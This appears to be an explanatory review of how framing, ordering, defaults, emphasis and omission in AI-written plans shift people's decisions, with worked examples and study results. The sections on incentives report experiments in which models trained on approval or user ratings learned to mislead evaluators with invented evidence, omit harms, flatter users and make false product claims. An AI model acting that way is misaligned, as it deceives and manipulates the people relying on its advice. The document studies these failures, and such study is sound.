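# How framing, ordering and omission in AI-written plans and recommendations affect what people decide

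## What is a presentation effect, and how is it measured?

A presentation effect is a difference in what people choose that comes from how the options are shown, when the options themselves stay the same. Psychologists and economists have studied such effects for more than four decades, mostly with options written by a human experimenter, doctor or official. The best-known case is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader chooses between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. Most people chose the certain programme when its result was described as 200 people saved, but most chose the gamble when that same result was described as 400 deaths.

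AI systems now write options of this sort. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reviews one example, in which software drafts radiotherapy treatment plans and clinicians judge whether they are acceptable. The person still decides, but the adviser (the AI system that writes the plan or recommendation) can affect the decision through both what it proposes and how it words and arranges the proposal.

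In an invented case, a patient with a serious illness can have surgery or take a drug for life, and a clinic asks an AI adviser to write up both options as plans. Five years later, 90 of every 100 patients who have the surgery are alive, compared with 85 of every 100 on the drug. Surgery requires three months of recovery and leaves 4 patients in 100 with lasting nerve damage. The drug has neither drawback but requires monthly blood tests. The text that reaches the reader (the person who decides whether to adopt a plan) can change in five ways while these facts stay fixed.

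- Framing describes the same facts in different words: "90 of 100 patients survive five years" in one version, "10 of 100 patients die within five years" in the other.
- An order effect is a change in choice that comes from the sequence in which the reader meets options or arguments: surgery stands first on the page in one version and second in the other.
- A default is the option that takes effect if the reader does nothing, or that already carries the tick: the consent form arrives with the surgery box ticked, or with the drug box ticked.
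- Emphasis gives some true facts more space, prominence or confidence than others: one version spends two paragraphs on survival and puts the nerve damage in a subordinate clause.
- Omission leaves out a risk, cost or alternative that bears on the choice: the nerve damage does not appear at all, or the drug does not.

An adviser can do any of these without intent, since every text has to put something first and word it somehow.

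Usage varies between fields. Political communication researchers often use "framing" for both the first and the fourth case. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* distinguishes equivalence frames, which put the same information in logically equal ways, from emphasis frames, which stress different aspects of an issue. Omission, meaning information left out of a text, is also different from omission bias, which is a decision-maker's preference for harm by inaction over harm by action. *OMIT the Action* (2026) measures this bias in language models.

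Wording can also change what an AI system recommends. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), language models received the same probabilities worded as gains and as losses, and their recommendation changed category in about a third of 6,644 cases. A presentation effect requires a change in a person's choice, so this change in the models' output does not count as one.

### Equal and unequal information

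Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write *A* for the set of alternatives and *f* for the frame. They define a frame as anything observable that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. Their examples include the order of names on a ballot and a retailer's default. The reader's choice is *c*(*A*, *f*). A presentation effect exists when the choice from the same alternatives differs between two frames *f* and *g*, so that *c*(*A*, *f*) ≠ *c*(*A*, *g*).

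Simple habits produce such a difference. One of Salant and Rubinstein's model readers adds a bonus to the value of the default option. If she values the drug at 7, the surgery at 6 and the bonus at 2, she chooses surgery when it is the default (8 against 7) and the drug when that is the default (9 against 6). Another model reader goes down a list and stops at the first option that is good enough. If both options are good enough, he always chooses the one listed first.

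Salant and Rubinstein also warn that information relevant to a rational assessment is not a frame, so omission does not qualify as one. Dropping the drug from the page changes *A*, the set of options. If the page leaves out the nerve damage instead, *A* stays the same but the reader knows less about one of the options, and if she then picks surgery, she may have reasoned correctly from the information she had.

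Selective reporting can change a reader's decision even when the reader knows exactly how the adviser selects its facts. Suppose, adapting a standard example from the economics of persuasion, that 30 patients in 100 would benefit from an operation and that a doctor operates whenever the chance of benefit is at least half. With a full report on each patient, she operates on 30. A coarser report marks those 30 patients and 30 of the other 70 as "suitable", and leaves out the detail that would tell them apart. Each marked patient has a 50% chance of benefit, so the doctor, reasoning correctly from the report, operates on all 60.

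Emphasis is closer to the boundary between changing the presentation and changing the information. If only the type size changes, the information is strictly the same. In practice, however, giving something more space usually means adding facts about it, and a confident tone implies that the evidence is strong. Selective emphasis therefore belongs in the same category as omission.

That leaves wording, order and defaults as the changes that keep the information equal. But "equal" can mean two things, and the difference affects how to read almost every experiment in the field. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other, as with 90% surviving and 10% dying. The descriptions are information equivalent only if the reader can infer nothing relevant from the writer's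 choice between them. A doctor is more likely to speak of survival when the treatment does well compared with the alternatives, so a patient can infer something about the treatment from her wording.

The argument is Bayesian. Let *C* be a background fact that matters to the choice, such as that the treatment beats the usual one. If writers use the survival wording more often when *C* is true than when it is false, then *C* is more probable given the survival wording than given the death wording. Suppose the probability of *C* starts at 50%, and writers use the survival wording 80% of the time when *C* is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A reader who sees the survival wording should raise the probability of *C* to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, and one who sees the death wording should lower it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Defaults can work the same way, because people tend to read a default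 as an implied recommendation from whoever set it.

Experiments assign wordings to participants at random, so the wording carries no clue, but participants may still read it as they would a doctor's wording. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, conclude that many laboratory framing effects do not show irrationality. A separate reason they give is that a reader may have no settled preference between two plans, in which case neither choice is wrong, even if the wording decides it. Many ordinary people seem to agree that wording can be a useful clue. In one of their experiments, just over half of the participants thought a patient would do well to be influenced by the doctor's wording.

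Inferring an endorsement from an AI adviser's wording is only as reliable as the link between that wording and the quality of the plan. If the model writes "90% survive" merely as a matter of style, a reader who takes it as an endorsement is mistaken, even though it is generally sensible to read advice that way. A measured effect of wording, order or default therefore shows that presentation changed the choice, but further argument is needed to show that it made the choice worse.

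### Measures

The basic measure of a presentation effect is the shift, which is the percentage of readers who adopt a plan under one presentation minus the percentage who adopt it under the other. In an invented example, 70% of readers adopt the surgery plan in version 1 and 50% in version 2, a shift of 20 percentage points. After an expert reviews the advice, adoption is 62% and 54%, a shift of 8 points.

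| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Shift | Odds ratio | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 2.33 | 0.41 |
| After review | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 1.39 | 0.16 |

The odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. Adoption of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and adoption of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 7/3 divided by 1, or 2.33. Many experiments report their results this way because the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes yields odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2.33 is easy to misread as meaning that readers of version 1 are 2.33 times as likely to adopt the plan, when they are actually 1.4 times as likely (70/50).

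Cohen's *h* puts both shares through a transformation before subtracting them:

*h* = 2·arcsin√*p*₁ − 2·arcsin√*p*₂

For the first row, *h* is 1.98 − 1.57 = 0.41. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a shift of a given number of points matters more. Moving from 75% to 95% is also a 20-point shift, but it has an *h* of 0.60 and an odds ratio of 6.3. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough benchmarks for small, medium and large effects, but advised people to prefer values from experience in their own field where they had any.

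All three numbers are net figures. A shift of 20 points means that the choices of at least 20% of readers depend on which version they see. The true proportion could be much higher (up to 80% in this example) if some readers move towards the plan while others move away from it. An experiment that shows each reader only one version cannot determine the true proportion.

These measures also don't show whether anyone ends up worse off. To measure that, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, compare the average payoffs of three readers: one without the AI's information, an ideal one who has it and draws every correct inference, and an actual one who reads it in the AI's words. The gap between the ideal and the actual reader is the loss due to presentation. Suppose a treatment is worth +10 if it works and −10 if it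 fails, and the AI's information sorts patients into two equal groups with a 70% and a 30% chance of success. Without the information, treating and not treating both average 0. The ideal reader treats only the first group and averages 2 per patient. If alarming words put an actual reader off treating half of that group, the average drops to 1, so the loss due to presentation is half the value of the information.

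This calculation needs a correct answer to score against. Cheng and colleagues had one because they used questions from the United States medical licensing examination, but few real plans have a known correct answer. Measuring the shift requires only two versions with the same content, though keeping the content the same takes some care. For one part of their work, Cheng and colleagues had a model write an analysis, split it into single factual claims, and rewrote the claims in a neutral style, so that differences in the final texts came from language and not from facts. Simulated readers, not people, made the choices in that part.

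### What remains after review

In expert review, someone trained in the field checks the advice before anyone adopts it. The surviving share is the shift that remains after review divided by the shift before it. In the invented example, it is 8/20, or 40%. It is not a standard statistic, but it measures how much of the effect of a slant in the text still reaches the decision.

The surviving share means little unless the shift before review is clearly different from zero, and it can exceed 100% if review makes the slant worse. It also depends on the scale used to measure the shift. Suppose the experts dislike the surgery plan and block it almost always, so that adoption after review is 4% in version 1 and 2% in version 2. The shift has fallen from 20 points to 2, a surviving share of 10%, which makes the review look like a good filter for slanted wording. But the odds ratio has only fallen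 from 2.33 to 2.04, and 84% of its logarithm survives. The shift in points shrank because the experts rejected the plan in both versions, not because they corrected the slant. Any surviving share should therefore be reported with both adoption rates.

Estimating the surviving share directly takes four groups with comparable readers and cases, so that each version of the plan is tested with and without review. Showing one reader both versions is a poor shortcut, because she may notice the difference and answer consistently only for that reason. The estimate can also be imprecise, because it divides one uncertain difference by another. With 200 decisions in each group, the invented example would give a 95% interval of roughly −8% to 111%, which excludes almost nothing of interest. With 2,000 in each group, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 57%, but half of all the decisions would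 need an expert's time.

Researchers mostly rely on three designs that stand in for the full experiment.

One design follows the same person before and after review. The reader decides, receives an expert's comments, and decides again. This shows directly who changes their mind and in which direction, and it needs fewer people. But someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it, so the design can understate the effect of review. It also measures review only if the expert's comments come between the two answers. In the human part of the study by Cheng and colleagues, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered a question, read an AI analysis, and could then revise their answer. This measures choices before and after advice, but no expert checked the advice, so the results cannot show what share of the effect survives review.

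Another approach gives experts and novices the same material and compares how far each group's judgments shift, which can show whether training weakens the effect. However, reviewing is a different task from deciding, because a reviewer knows that her job is to find fault and often has someone else's draft decision in front of her. Many of these comparisons also vary whether the machine's advice is right, not how it is presented. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product, some of them deliberately wrong.

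Experiments of that type measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a formal definition that covers two failures: following a wrong instruction from the machine, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If readers adopt 95% of plans in either version because they accept whatever the adviser proposes, automation bias is strong but the presentation effect is zero. Automation bias still affects the surviving share, because a reviewer who accepts the machine's text unchecked passes on any slant it has.

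In the design closest to ordinary practice, an expert reviews a novice's choice. For example, a junior doctor reads one version of the plan and makes a decision, which a senior doctor then confirms or changes. If junior doctors are randomly assigned a version, the difference between versions in their own decisions is the shift before review, and the difference in the final decisions is the shift after it. The design cannot by itself show how the senior doctor reached her verdict. She may have read the same slanted text, relied on the junior doctor's judgement, or gone back to the patient's notes. To separate these possibilities, the experimenter has to vary what the senior doctor sees.

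## Why might an AI adviser slant a plan without being told to?

Developers train an AI adviser by adjusting it until its output scores well on some measure. If slanted text scores better than even-handed text, training will produce slanted text, whether or not anyone wanted it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) applied this reasoning to AI systems that advise people on how to reach a goal, and proposed a measure that would not reward the slant.

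### Two ways to score advice

Suppose a developer scores advice by its results. Advice has results only if someone follows it, so a text that persuades more readers scores higher. Drexler makes the point in words. In symbols, the adviser maximises

*P*(accept) · *V*(accepted) + (1 − *P*(accept)) · *V*(refused)

where *P*(accept) is the probability that the reader adopts the plan, and the two *V* terms are the value of what follows if she adopts it and if she refuses. Call this the results objective. Drexler's alternative, the conditional objective, scores advice by the result it would have if the reader adopted it:

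*V*(accepted)

The probability of acceptance has dropped out, so the adviser gains nothing by raising it.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the reader adopts it and 0 if she refuses, and that 50% of readers adopt it when the adviser describes it evenly, but 90% do when the adviser slants the description.

| | Even description | Slanted description |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who adopt the plan | 50% | 90% |
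| Score on the results objective | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Score on the conditional objective | 10 | 10 |

Under the results objective, the slant gains 4 points, which is the rise in adoption (0.4) times the difference in points between adopting and refusing (10). The incentive to slant therefore grows with how highly the adviser rates its own plan. If refusing were better than adopting, a slant against the plan would gain points instead.

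The slant helps readers if the plan really is worth 10 to them, but 10 is the adviser's figure. Suppose one patient minds the risk of nerve damage so much that surgery is worth −5 to her. The slanted text lowers her expected value from −2.5 to −4.5 but still raises the adviser's score. Drexler points out that people's preferences often do not reduce to a known, consistent number. He suggests asking the adviser for a set of options with different mixtures of cost, benefit and risk, and letting the person choose.

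The two objectives can also lead to different plans. Suppose a milder plan is worth only 7, but 90% of readers would adopt it if it were described evenly. It scores 6.3 on the results objective, against 5 for the better plan, so the adviser proposes the milder one and can describe it without any slant. The conditional objective has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how many people would accept a plan. An adviser using it would choose a diet worth 11 over a treatment worth 10, even if only 1% of patients would start the diet and half would accept the treatment. Developers who want advice to be useful have a legitimate reason to care about acceptance, which makes the results objective tempting.

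### Weak points in the conditional objective

A tie at 10 against 10 gives the adviser no reason either to slant the text or to avoid slanting it. An adviser trained only on the conditional objective could write either version, depending on habits from the rest of its training. To rule out the slant, the developer has to add something, such as a penalty for leaving out a serious risk.

The tie itself may also fail. Drexler's argument holds only if the value of an adopted plan doesn't depend on how likely the reader was to adopt it. That is true for a fixed reader who carries out the plan in a fixed way, but wording can change who adopts the plan. Suppose half of all patients would gain 16 from an operation and the other half would gain 4. If a reassuring text persuades everyone, the average gain among those who accept is 10. If an alarming text puts off exactly the patients who would gain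 4, that average rises to 16. A developer who measures *V*(accepted) from the people who accepted will reward the alarming text, even though it lowers the average gain across all patients advised from 10 to 8. Assigning the plan to test patients at random, whatever they read, would remove this distortion.

Random assignment would not help where wording affects how well people carry out the plan. A patient who has read a confident account of a lifelong drug may keep up with the monthly blood tests, while one who has read a balanced account may give up after a year. If the drug is worth 12 to a patient who persists and 8 to one who doesn't, overconfident wording produces a higher *V*(accepted), and the patient really does benefit. The developer could instead score every plan under one standard description, but that score would not measure the effect of the adviser's own writing.

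Drexler worries that because developers compete for users, the market will reward appealing advice over good advice if a system's success is measured by demand for its output. He compares this with news stories that win attention and are often false.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this idea with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model, playing 20 different people, chose between the texts, and El and Zou trained the two models on the winners. A judge model checked for misrepresented products, disinformation and similar faults. These faults became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

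The absolute changes in the sales task were small. Depending on the training method, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% of Llama's pitches to as much as 2.60%, and from 0.91% of Qwen's to as much as 1.43%. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell. More misrepresentation also did not always bring many more wins. The Qwen model with the largest rise in misrepresentation had a win rate against its untrained version only 0.08 percentage points above an even split. Real people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions 520 times out of 925, so the training had improved their appeal outside the simulation. El and Zou's results support Drexler's warning about the direction in which competition pushes advice, but they do not suggest that competition quickly fills advice with falsehoods.

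### Training on human approval

Whether current AI advisers have an incentive to slant a plan depends on how developers train them. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. The developer starts with a language model that can already answer questions, and has it write several responses to the same prompt.
2. People compare the responses in pairs and pick the one they prefer.
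3. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a number *r* so that the gaps between numbers predict people's choices. In the usual version, people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), so a gap of 1 means that they prefer it 73% of the time.
4. The developer adjusts the language model to write responses with a high *r*, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

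In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the last step of RLHF as maximising the average reward minus (1/β) times the distance from the starting model, where β sets how hard the developer pushes for reward. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of writing a response is proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the response's reward. If the starting model slants a plan 20% of the time, and raters' preferences give the slanted version a reward 1 higher than the even version, the trained model slants the plan 40% of the time with β = 1 and 65% with β = 2. If raters prefer the even version by the same margin, slanting falls to 8% with β = 1.

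Training on approval rewards the text of a plan and doesn't measure what happens after someone adopts it, so it is close to maximising *P*(accept) alone. In one respect this is worse than training on results, because a bad plan that reads well scores as high as a good one. But the person who rates a treatment plan is not the patient who has to live with it, and a careful rater who marks down any response that omits a risk would train the slant out.

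The direction of the slant therefore depends on what raters reward. Shapira and colleagues tested this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored agreement higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. As they generated more responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the mistake increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest. So approval training can make a model more honest on some questions and less honest on others in the same set. On measuring sycophancy, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a model can be polite, or admit uncertainty, without endorsing the user's error.

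A sycophantic adviser will describe surgery favourably to a patient who writes that she is leaning towards it, and the drug favourably to a patient who is leaning towards the drug. Both plans are slanted, but in opposite directions, so the slants may cancel out in an average across patients. An experimenter who checks only whether the adviser favours surgery overall would then miss them.

### When raters cannot check

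Raters can reward accuracy only if they can recognise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models of about 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to pick the right answer. They used two reward models for this task, one built for it and one built from general preferences between chatbots. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

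| Task and reward | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented evidence and selective quotations from the story, and their arguments were more consistent than before. Quoting selectively emphasizes some passages and omits others.

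A later check of the code changes how to read these numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and since the reward model could not check its answers, training could reward only plausible argument.

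Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not rerun the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The cuts were milder for that model, and they thought the faults probably explained less of the effect there.

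*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many companies also have to shorten their training texts, and that hiding the story imitates a supervisor who has no time to read it. The second argument is somewhat persuasive for advice, since people who rate a treatment plan often cannot check it against the trial reports. But their model also lacked the information it needed to answer honestly, which a developer would normally try to avoid. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce persuasive errors when neither the model nor the rater has the facts, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces such errors.

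### Ratings from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has caused problems in real products. They attribute those problems to feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up in a chat window, rather than from paid annotators. A plausible explanation for the difference is Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because someone with a mistaken belief will prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this.

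The best-known case of excessive flattery in a released product is an update to the GPT-4o model that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

In simulations, training a chatbot on user ratings has also taught it to leave out important information. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a pleasant experience at first and gave the chatbot better ratings. The chatbot learned to omit the harmful consequences so that more users would go ahead and rate it highly. Williams and colleagues call this particular set-up unrealistic.

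In another of their simulations, about therapy, only 2% of users responded favorably to harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it to those users while behaving properly with the rest. A test on typical users would have found little wrong.

The work closest to product advice is *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a shop where an AI assistant had access to product details but the customer could see only the price. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, Llama-3-8b claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 67.9% of cases where the product details showed otherwise, up from 11.8% before training. Where the details did not mention the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's probability estimates, measured with multiple-choice questions, suggested that training had not made it much worse at identifying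 the facts.

Most of these figures concern false claims, which are easier to catch than slants. But Liang and colleagues also found more paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Their example is an investment adviser who says that a fund has historically shown strong returns without mentioning its high risk. A customer who rates the advice immediately has had no chance to discover the omission. Ratings from customers who had used the product for a while would come closer to Drexler's conditional objective, though they would leave out customers who never bought it.

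These models are all small, and most of the customers and users are simulated, so the experiments are better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of its strength in commercial advisers.

### Slants without an incentive

Training on approval can only strengthen a slant that the starting model already sometimes produces. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. Some slants must therefore have a source other than this training, and ordinary summarising errors are an obvious one.

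Suppose the clinic's adviser condenses a 30-page trial report into two paragraphs. The report gives the survival figures in its opening summary and the rate of nerve damage in a table near the end. A model that draws mostly on the opening will keep the survival figures and omit the rate of nerve damage, even if no one rewarded it for persuasion. It may also turn a limited finding into a general one, for example by leaving out that every patient in the trial was under 60. Researchers have measured such shifts in AI-written summaries.

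Drexler wrote that, under the conditional objective, the adviser's competence would still limit the quality of its assessments of costs, benefits and risks. Errors from limited competence may not average out over many plans. For example, if trial reports tend to put benefits first and harms later, a model that loses detail from the later pages will repeatedly make treatments look safer than they are.

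## How far do wording and emphasis shift the choice?

The best-known estimate of how much wording shifts choices comes from Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. They gave 152 people a version that described the outcomes as lives saved and 155 people a version that described them as deaths. Both versions offered a choice between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with a one-in-three chance that all 600 people would live and a two-in-three chance that all would die. In the first version, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% in the second, a difference of 50 percentage points.

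Later estimates are smaller. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. This is a shift of about 27 percentage points if the shares choosing an option under the two wordings are equally far above and below 50%. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 136 papers with a much wider range of tasks and found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, or 14 points by the same conversion.

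None of these figures applies directly to the clinic's adviser. The disease problem involves a gamble, whereas "90 of 100 patients survive" describes a single property of one option favorably. Psychologists call this attribute framing and treat it as a separate effect.

### Why wording changes choices

The standard explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Suppose, for simplicity, that the felt value of an outcome is the square root of the number of lives, with a minus sign for deaths. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or 8.2, so people prefer the certain programme. When the same outcomes are described as deaths,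 400 certain deaths have a value of −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths has a value of −16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

The theory also holds that losses weigh more than gains, often about twice as much. This doesn't change the calculation for the disease problem, although people often cite it as the reason for the result. Doubling both losses gives −40 and −32.7, so the gamble still has the smaller loss. The extra weight matters when a plan mixes gains and losses. If the adviser describes surgery as a gain in survival with a risk of nerve damage, the nerve damage gets the extra weight and the survival benefit doesn't. If it describes the drug as causing more deaths than surgery, the deaths and the nerve damage are both losses and get the same extra weight.

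Sher and McKenzie's explanation is that the wording leaks information, as when the doctor speaks of survival. Their standard example is a glass with water up to the halfway line. Speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full, and listeners who hear "half empty" tend to infer that it was.

The disease problem may also leak information in a simpler way, because readers may take its two versions to mean slightly different things. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, point out that the gain version mentions only the people saved, while the loss version states that 400 will die. Someone could read "200 people are saved" as "at least 200". David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the options specified exact numbers, but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had found that it survived adding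 the word "exactly". Ambiguity therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The two theories predict different results when readers learn that an AI picked the wording of its advice at random. If readers respond to wording because they take it as a clue, the shift in their choices should shrink. If the shift comes from how people value gains and losses, it should change little.

### Relative and absolute risk

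Numbers can also appear in different formats. In the clinic's example, 15 of every 100 patients on the drug die within five years, compared with 10 of every 100 who have surgery. An adviser can describe the benefit of surgery in three ways:

- a relative risk reduction of one third (5 fewer deaths out of 15);
- an absolute risk reduction of 5 percentage points;
- a number needed to treat of 20, meaning that 20 patients must have surgery instead of the drug for one more to be alive after five years.

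*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a 2011 Cochrane systematic review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, covers experiments on these formats from 35 studies. Relative risk reductions made benefits seem larger than absolute reductions did, by 0.41 standard deviations, and were more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations. They were also more persuasive than the number needed to treat, by 0.65 standard deviations. People understood the relative and absolute formats about equally well. The pattern was similar for health professionals and patients.

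These differences partly reflect missing information as well as wording, because a relative reduction on its own leaves out the starting risk. Surgery would also cut deaths by a third if it reduced them from 15 to 10 in 100,000, and few people would accept a risk of nerve damage for that. "One third" can be accurate, but a reader who sees only that figure has to guess the most important number, the starting risk.

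### How often AI summaries change the tone

A model that summarizes a text can change its framing without inventing anything. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the framing-change rate is the percentage of summaries whose label differs from the source's.

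They also measured whether summaries leaned too heavily on the opening. They split each source into three equal parts and used another model to turn each part, and the summary, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted a summary as over-weighting the opening if its similarity to the opening was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle, on a scale that runs up to 1.

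| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Opening over-weighted, reviews | Opening over-weighted, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

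The average rates are 26.4% for changes of tone and 10.1% for over-weighting the opening. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The newest two, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, over-weighted the opening most often and had the highest rates of changed tone on interviews, so these results don't suggest that better models do less of this.

Most changes of tone were mild. For the four models in the first version of Alessa and colleagues' study, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, and reversals between positive and negative made up at most 4% of summaries for any model. These models therefore tended to make product reviews sound less enthusiastic. In interviews, the usual changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

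The rates may also be too high, because the classifier makes mistakes. When Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, it matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would have different labels even if no summary changed the tone. That is as high as the rates for three of the six models on reviews. Mistakes probably cause fewer mismatches than this, since a classifier that mislabels a review will often mislabel its summary in the same way. Still, the figures for those three models are weak evidence of real changes in tone.

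The measure of over-weighting has a different problem, which is that it may count balanced summaries as favouring the opening. When Alessa and colleagues had Llama-3-8B summarise the beginning, middle and end of each review separately, with equal space for each, the share of summaries counted as over-weighting the opening rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. When they shuffled the sentences before the model read them, the share was 11.5%. This may be because people often open a review with their main point, so a balanced summary resembles the opening more than the middle. If so, part of the 10.1% average reflects how people write reviews rather than how the models summarise them.

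One peer reviewer objected that the study did not compare models with human summarisers, and that some changes of emphasis are reasonable editing. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a customer's review should preserve the customer's judgement, and that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers are not an option. The reply is fair for review summaries, but a clinic choosing between an AI adviser and a junior doctor's notes would need the comparison.

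### When the question carries the frame

An adviser can also adopt the framing of the person asking. A patient may write that an operation has a 60% chance of success, or a 40% chance of not succeeding. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tested this with 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, at four probabilities of success from 20% to 80%. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

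About a third of the recommendations changed with the wording, and 98.1% of those changes were to or from "uncertain". Only 0.63% of all cases switched between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 of the 2,153 changes, the model answered "uncertain" to the gain wording and "no" to the loss wording. In another 681, it answered "yes" to the gain wording and "uncertain" to the loss wording. The loss wording therefore made the models more cautious. A test that counted only switches between "yes" and "no" would not detect this shift, but the difference between "I can't say" and "don't do it" can determine what a patient decides.

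Random variation is too small to explain the result. On a subset of the decisions, reworded as ordinary conversation, three of the models gave different answers to the same wording in 7.1% of repeated runs and to opposite wordings in 34.3%. When the prompt stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the rate of changed recommendations fell to 6.7%, so most of the difference came from which number the model saw. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced each answer. They judged the answers to loss wording riskier in tone (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and more directive (3.55 against 3.23).

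Whether this is a fault depends partly on what the patient's wording reveals. A patient who writes about the chance of failure may be more worried about it, and an adviser who took that into account would be acting as a good doctor does. But the patient may simply have copied the number from a leaflet. In either case, an answer that matches her wording can make a frame she picked up by accident look like independent advice. How much this affects patients' decisions is unknown.

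Chandramouli and Gernand measured larger effects in the models' own choices, using problems much closer to the original disease problem. Six models chose between a certain result and a gamble in scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each with a gain version and a loss version. In some runs the model could first open as many as four of seven information cards, with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. The gap is the percentage of choices for the certain result under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording, calculated before rounding.

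| Model | Certain choice, gain wording, no cards | Certain choice, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 6 points |
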